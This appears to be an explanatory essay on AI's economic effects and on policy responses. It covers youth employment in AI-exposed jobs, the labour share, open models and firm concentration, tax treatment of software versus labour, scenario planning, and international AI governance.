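US employers have hired fewer novices in the occupations most exposed to AI, although they would seem to have a reason to hire more if AI helps novices most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$), compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

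Employers have mostly reduced hiring of young people and have not dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed little. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly for help with their own work. This pattern would be expected from Acemoglu and Johnson's distinction between automation and human-complementary technology.

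It is also compatible with the call-centre study, which followed existing workers and could not show how many people the company would hire next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks, and complements knowledge that comes from experience. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little experience.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Before adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting further for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because it might remove the influence of another cause or,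 if AI replaces what colleges teach, part of AI's own effect. Employment trends in more and less exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens one of the main rival explanations, that interest rates caused it.

There is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Over the period, employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses government survey data for June to August 2026 and finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to earlier summers, to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when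 the count included people who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed.

A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job less exposed to AI does not appear in the unemployment rate. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent. This resembles Brynjolfsson and Unger's worse future in that people change occupations instead of becoming unemployed, but it does not show that their new jobs pay less. Nothing in the data resembles the wage collapse in Korinek's AGI scenarios.

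Workers' share of American income is now the lowest on record. The labour share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Labor share at its lowest level*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6 percent for the third quarter, but it uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. The 2026 scenarios by Korinek and his co-authors use a third measure, since even their modest scenario ends at 59.4 percent.

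Most of the decline in labor's share of US national income happened before generative AI. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a speech by the Federal Reserve official Barr, who said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. AI may have contributed to the latest drop of a point or two, but so may the causes of the earlier decline.

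A falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay, because average hourly pay is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If the share fell from 55 to 53 percent over four years while output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year, the rate Syverson found for the period since mid-2022, pay would still rise by about 5 percent. With a constant share, it would rise by 9 percent.

### Large firms and open models

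Industrial concentration, the combined market share of the largest firms in an industry, has risen in the United States and many other rich countries since the early 1980s. Brynjolfsson and Unger think AI could continue or reverse this trend.

Large firms may keep gaining market share, partly because advanced AI models are expensive. In 2023 "The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence" put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at more than 100 million dollars and the cost of running it at about 700,000 dollars a day, and expected training costs to reach billions. Estimates cited in the call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show the cost of computing alone rising from about 5 million dollars for GPT-3 to 65 million for GPT-4. Large firms also have more customers and so more data for training. Even if models were cheap, AI might help large firms more because their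 managers have more complicated operations to coordinate.

The argument for a reversal depends on open models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Brynjolfsson and Unger gave two examples, LLaMA from Meta and Koala from the University of California, Berkeley. They also quoted a leaked memo by a Google researcher who thought open models might come to dominate the expensive private ones.

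Open models can help small firms more the closer they are to the best closed models. If open models are only a few months behind, a small firm that can pay for the computing gets nearly the same technology as a large one, and the leading laboratories can charge extra only for what open models cannot yet do. The Google researcher expected open models to improve quickly because many people can try out changes to a small model faster than a single team can revise a large one.

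Large firms would keep other advantages even if an open model were as good as the best closed one, because downloading a model does not give a firm customer data or reorganize its business. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond review studies of older kinds of AI, which found that adopters tended to be larger, younger and more productive than other firms. One study found that firms that invested in AI grew faster afterwards. But Brynjolfsson and Unger suggest that AI could lead more inventive people to own small firms instead of working for large ones.

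### Exposure across countries

Gopinath cites an IMF working paper's estimates of the share of workers in each country whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. The share is at least 60 percent in the United States and the United Kingdom, close to 40 percent in Brazil and South Africa, and less than 30 percent in India. Rich countries are more exposed because more of their people are professionals and managers, whereas many people in India still work in agriculture.

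These percentages are not forecasts of job losses, because AI that can do many of a job's tasks may make the worker either more valuable or unnecessary. Gopinath gives the example of a radiologist who becomes more valuable by using AI to analyse images better. The American payroll data provide another example. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent between late 2022 and mid-2026, while employment of the youngest workers fell. Gopinath expects rich countries to become more polarized, with many workers affected and only some of them getting the full benefit.

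India's low exposure to AI protects it from sudden disruption, but it also leaves fewer jobs in which AI could raise productivity. An export industry can still be vulnerable when the national average is low. Companies in rich countries moved call-centre work to India because wages were lower there. If software answers the calls, the wage difference no longer matters and companies can bring the work home. Gopinath fears that poorer countries would then lose one of their main advantages in world trade and find it harder to catch up with rich ones.

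The call-centre study shows how AI could also have the opposite effect. In the study, 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, and the assistant improved their English as well as their speed. A tool like that makes offshore workers more attractive to American employers. A version that could handle the whole conversation would make those workers unnecessary, so the risk Gopinath fears grows as the technology improves.

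Acemoglu and Johnson also worry about poorer countries, because firms everywhere will soon adopt labour-saving technology from rich countries. Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri are less certain. They write that earlier research suggested AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries by replacing unskilled labour, but that generative AI could also serve as a tutor and programming assistant where experts are scarce.

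### Local adaptation in Togo and Sierra Leone

Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, describe what it took to make AI useful in some of the world's poorest countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government adapted machine-learning software designed to target online advertisements so that it could send cash to its poorest residents. It used the software to look for signs of poverty, such as underdeveloped villages in satellite images and low prepaid balances in phone records.

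Besides the software, the government and its partners built a payment system that worked for every mobile subscriber, and interviewed tens of thousands of people to make sure the system reflected what poverty meant locally. They planned to end the programme after the pandemic. A system like this can become less accurate once people understand it, because those who know that a low phone balance brings money can keep their balance low. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and Blumenstock found that people learned to change their phone use in response to such rules, and that an algorithm designed to anticipate this worked better.

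A permanent programme would also have to explain to people why they did or did not qualify. Few people in rural Togo minded the government or companies seeing their data, a common worry in Europe and the United States, but many wanted to know whether their neighbours would see it.

In Sierra Leone, a local organization tested TheTeacher.AI, a chatbot for teachers that resembles ChatGPT but follows the local curriculum and works over poor connections. According to slides by Björkegren, the country's primary schools have 42 pupils per teacher, 6 percent have electricity and 1 percent have internet access, so ordinary digital tools would be of little use there. At first many teachers could not phrase questions that produced useful answers. After training and experimentation, a small group came to use the chatbot regularly to plan lessons and explain concepts.

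The teachers' alternative to AI was often a web search. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, by Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, reports that only 2 percent of the search results for the teachers' questions contained material from Sierra Leone. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from AI, rated the AI's answers as more relevant, helpful and correct than the search results. These ratings do not show whether pupils learned more.

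## What the authors asked governments to do and what has happened since

AI was useful in Togo and Sierra Leone because people adapted it to a particular purpose. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to influence AI's purpose on a much larger scale. Korinek wants governments to prepare for several possible outcomes, and Gopinath, Bremmer and Suleyman want countries to agree on common rules.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

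Acemoglu and Johnson propose five steps to make AI complement workers instead of replacing them. One is to give consumers ownership of their data and tax digital advertisements. Many AI companies take consumers' data without paying for it, and those that sell advertising profit from holding people's attention by any means available. The two measures would make other business models more attractive.

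Their 2026 paper with David Autor lists nine policies, which do not include the advertising tax. Their concern about data has also shifted from consumers to workers. Acemoglu and colleagues want legal protection for people whose work companies use to train AI, including the companies' own staff, and write that "few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them." The best agents in the call-centre study did something similar when the assistant learned from their chats.

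Acemoglu and Johnson also want workers to have a say in how AI develops, and they want limits on poorly tested AI in hiring, firing and surveillance. Surveillance can raise profits without making anyone more productive, because an employer who can watch people constantly has less need to motivate them with good pay. The 2026 paper gives the example of a call-centre company in Colombia that put cameras in employees' homes. Software marked people as idle if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of anyone caught eating at their desk.

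The remaining steps are equal tax treatment of workers and equipment, public money for research into AI that works with human experts, and a government unit that advises other agencies on AI. The research is needed because some combinations of a person and an AI system do better than either alone, while others do worse. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. But they were still asking for the advisory unit in 2026. It also seemed to them that most investment in workplace AI was going to other kinds of AI, though they admit that nobody has good figures.

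### The tax gap between workers and software

The tax proposal is the most precise of the five and is based on earlier research. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

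An invented example shows how such a gap can make the more expensive option look cheaper. A worker will do a job for $35,000 a year after tax. Software could do the same job for $43,500 a year, with $15,000 covering the value it loses as it ages and $28,500 providing the after-tax return its investors require. The tax on software applies only to the return.

| Tax on wages | Tax on the software's return | Cost of the worker | Cost of the software |
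|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $35,000 | $43,500 |
| 30% | 30% | $50,000 | $55,700 |
| 30% | 20.2% | $50,000 | $50,700 |
| 30% | 1.8% | $50,000 | $44,000 |

With no taxes or with equal tax rates, the employer hires the worker. At 1.8 percent, the employer buys the software, although the software uses more resources.

The two lowest rates on software are estimates from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) for packaged software bought by corporations, before and after the tax act of July 2025. The act permanently lets companies deduct the whole cost of software and equipment at once instead of over several years, and an early deduction is worth more than a late one. The rate on equipment fell from 10.8 to 3.3 percent. Companies that borrow to buy equipment can also deduct the interest, which turns the tax into a subsidy of about 21 percent.

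The United States did the opposite of what Acemoglu and Johnson asked. *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a 2020 Brookings paper, had considered cutting back the immediate tax deduction known as bonus depreciation.

The act's effect on automation is probably modest, however. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it lowered the overall cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 percent. The invented example exaggerates the effect because real software loses value quickly, and the tax does not affect that part of its cost. The gap also does not extend to staff training, which companies could already deduct at once. The estimated tax rate on training is 1.8 percent, the same as for software.

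Closing the gap would help more, if the 2020 paper is right. It estimates that the best tax rates are about 18 percent for labour and 27 percent for capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. If the government can't change those rates, the paper recommends a tax of about 10 percent on capital used in tasks that people could do nearly as well. Firms would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10 percent. Employment would rise by 1.1 percent, and the economy would lose little because the tax would stop only so-so automation.

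ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), from a think tank that favours technological innovation, objects that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. A tax on all equipment could do this, because machines can also make workers more productive, and in Korinek's model investment keeps wages rising while some tasks still need people. A tax on automation alone would avoid much of this harm, but tax officials would have to know which machines replace workers.

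European finance ministers have received advice similar to Acemoglu and Johnson's. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a background note for their September meeting in Dublin, recommends correcting distortions between taxes on capital and labour without unduly discouraging innovation.

### Whether officials can identify helpful AI

Joshua Gans doubts that AI needs steering. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he disputes two assumptions in their book *Power and Progress*. One is that AI will bring only small productivity gains for now. He points to programmers whose output rose by as much as 50 percent with AI tools, and argues that firms adopt AI only where the gain is large, because they have to reorganize so much to use it. The other is that employers are short-sighted about what workers contribute. But hospitals, as Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report,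 kept hiring radiologists after AI experts predicted that machines would replace them.

Gans's argument about adoption is persuasive if firms choose whatever produces most, but Acemoglu and colleagues describe a case in which they would not. Suppose a firm pays $80,000 to a worker who could earn and produce $50,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $70,000. Even a far-sighted firm would buy the machine to save $10,000, but the economy would lose $20,000 because it would have spent $70,000 to free a worker whose time is worth $50,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

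Gans complains that the policies in the 2026 paper have no clear connection to any market failure. The tax gap and the overpaid worker partly answer this, since both are specific faults. His complaint is fairer for proposals such as building expertise in government, which might be sensible whether or not companies automate too much.

Even if the market is biased, officials can only correct it by favouring particular tools, and Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples show how hard that would be. Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners, explains tasks and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The authors guess that the two use much the same technology, and say that the employers' intentions differ. They do not know whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant to control people too. If an official approved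 it for public funding, an employer could still change how it was used afterwards.

A Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot for drivers with impaired hearing, who had trouble phoning customers when a building was locked. Their customer reviews had been worse than other drivers', and the chatbot closed that gap. They also began to outperform the other drivers, probably because they had more experience. The US patent office's AI search tool is harder to assess. Nearly 80 percent of examiners had used an AI search feature by June 2024. It could make their expertise more valuable if they use the time saved for deeper analysis, but not if the office simply needs fewer of them.

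Acemoglu and colleagues accept that targeting helpful AI "in the abstract" is difficult. They would start with health care and education because the government is a very large buyer of both, paying for 43 percent of American health care and 92 percent of schooling before university. A buyer can test a tool, set conditions and stop paying, without having to classify every AI product in the economy. They cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all within a decade. That is good evidence that governments can spread a technology, but little evidence of whether they can pick one that helps workers.

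Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules so that nurses with AI tools can do some of the work reserved for doctors. This may well benefit patients and nurses, but it also creates a tension within the plan, because the paper does not classify these tools as clearly good for workers.

### Preparing for several futures

Korinek's proposals require less foresight. Because experts disagree widely about AI, he wants governments to test their taxes, welfare systems and financial rules against each of his three scenarios, and to fix whatever fails. A pension system that relies on payroll taxes, for example, might cope with business as usual but run out of money if wages collapsed. Teams of experts would regularly revise each scenario's probability, using AI test results, investment, adoption by businesses and, last of all, productivity and employment statistics.

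He also suggests a small basic income that governments can increase if necessary. At first, having a system to pay it would matter more than the amount, because a government that waits for mass unemployment would have to build that system during the crisis. Togo had to do this during the pandemic. Increasing the payment would still be expensive. In a country with 100 million adults, $50 a month costs $60 billion a year, and $1,000 a month costs $1.2 trillion.

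Korinek thinks the money to help people would exist, because replacing workers with machines would sharply raise output even as it lowered wages. The money would be hard to collect, because a government that relies on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help, and the owners of AI companies may be in another country.

That problem came up in December 2025, when the IMF tried scenario planning itself at a workshop of economists and AI experts that Korinek helped organize.

 

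*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, who worked in six groups. Their views are not the IMF's official position. All the groups assumed that by the early 2030s AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and physical work, but they made different assumptions about how quickly the economy would adopt it. Each group first considered what would happen if policies stayed the same, and then what governments could do.

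On the slower path, which the organizers called the baseline, regulation, public resistance and a lack of skills and infrastructure hold back adoption. Licences and unions protect many older workers, but younger ones have more trouble. On the "runaway" path, automation spreads through the whole economy within five years. Many people lose their jobs and can't repay their loans, so banks lose money too. Economic power becomes concentrated in a few large AI companies.

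The participants concluded that welfare should depend less on having a job, and that taxes should fall more on unusually high profits and on individuals' income from capital. They advised against blunt "robot taxes". For the slower path they favoured temporary help, such as retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Some doubted that retraining would help much if the new occupations were shrinking too. They saw a need to consider a universal basic income only in more extreme cases.

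The exercise drew on Korinek's method but covered a narrower range of scenarios than his. Both paths assumed very capable AI, so the groups never tested a future in which progress stalls. They also did not estimate costs, which a real stress test of a tax or pension system would need to do. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise regularly and collecting better data on who uses AI and for what.

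The workshop also discussed a danger that Gopinath raised in 2023. If many banks and funds rely on the same few AI models, they may all interpret news alike and sell the same assets at once. Each sale lowers prices and can prompt more selling. Gopinath warned that this could put herd mentality "on steroids", and that opaque models would make it hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Barhoumi and colleagues want supervisors to record which institutions use AI and how much they have invested in the AI industry, and to make sure these institutions hold enough capital to absorb sudden losses.

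### International rules

Gopinath worries most that countries will regulate AI in incompatible ways, which would slow the spread of its benefits and feed rivalry between them. She wants global principles that national laws can build on, as the Paris Agreement gives countries a common framework for climate policy. She also supports an expert group like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments but cannot make them act on it.

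Bremmer and Suleyman, writing in the same issue of Finance & Development, offer five principles for the rules themselves:

- **Precautionary:** guard against catastrophe even though the possible benefits are vast.
- **Agile:** change the rules as quickly as the technology changes.
- **Inclusive:** work with AI companies and make them parties to international agreements.
- **Impermeable:** leave no gaps, make joining easy and make leaving costly.
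- **Targeted:** use different tools for different risks.

Impermeability is the hardest to achieve. Software is easy to copy, so a dangerous model released by one defector could spread everywhere. By contrast, if one country leaves a climate agreement, the others' cuts still reduce warming. If each developer has a 99 percent chance of obeying the rules, independently of the others, the chance that at least one breaks them is 18 percent with 20 developers and 63 percent with 100. Bremmer and Suleyman expect the number of developers to grow, and they write that the United States and China each want supremacy in AI and want to deny it to the other. They do not explain what would deter either country from leaving an agreement.

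Their principles also conflict with each other. Inspectors can enforce a rule strictly only if it stays the same long enough for them to check who is following it, which is difficult if the rules must keep up with AI. One compromise would be to keep the duty to allow inspections unchanged and let experts update the technical limits.

Other proposals in the issue also conflict with a watertight regime. Acemoglu and Johnson want more competition among AI developers, which would mean more developers that might break the rules. Brynjolfsson and Unger hope that open models will help small firms, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a regime that tried to stop every dangerous release would have to restrict the most capable open models.

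Landemore would give ordinary citizens a larger part in such decisions. Politicians have often ignored big public consultations because they could not make sense of thousands of comments, and she thinks AI can help by translating, summarizing and showing where people agree. In December 2022, Meta brought together 6,000 users from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual worlds, with simple AI managing the speaking time. Landemore concedes there was no evidence yet that AI ran discussions better than people did. Governments could also ignore citizens' advice, just as they could ignore an expert panel's.

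The proposal for an expert panel has come closest to being carried out. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which grew out of the British safety summit of 2023, also reviews research for governments and cites Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

National rules have not converged in the same way. Gopinath praised the EU's proposed law, which sorts AI uses by risk, and an American executive order on AI. The EU law took effect in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its requirements for high-risk uses. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Gopinath also wanted chips and data to move freely between countries, while the Dublin note discusses whether Europe should build up its own AI industry in case it loses access to foreign models.

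AI companies have made international promises, as Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, but only voluntary ones. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. They promised to publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limits, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them, so they fall far short of the "impermeable" governance the two men called for.

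In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for the scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI between governments. Countries can use the dialogue to work out the global principles that Gopinath asked for in December 2023, but the compact is not legally binding.
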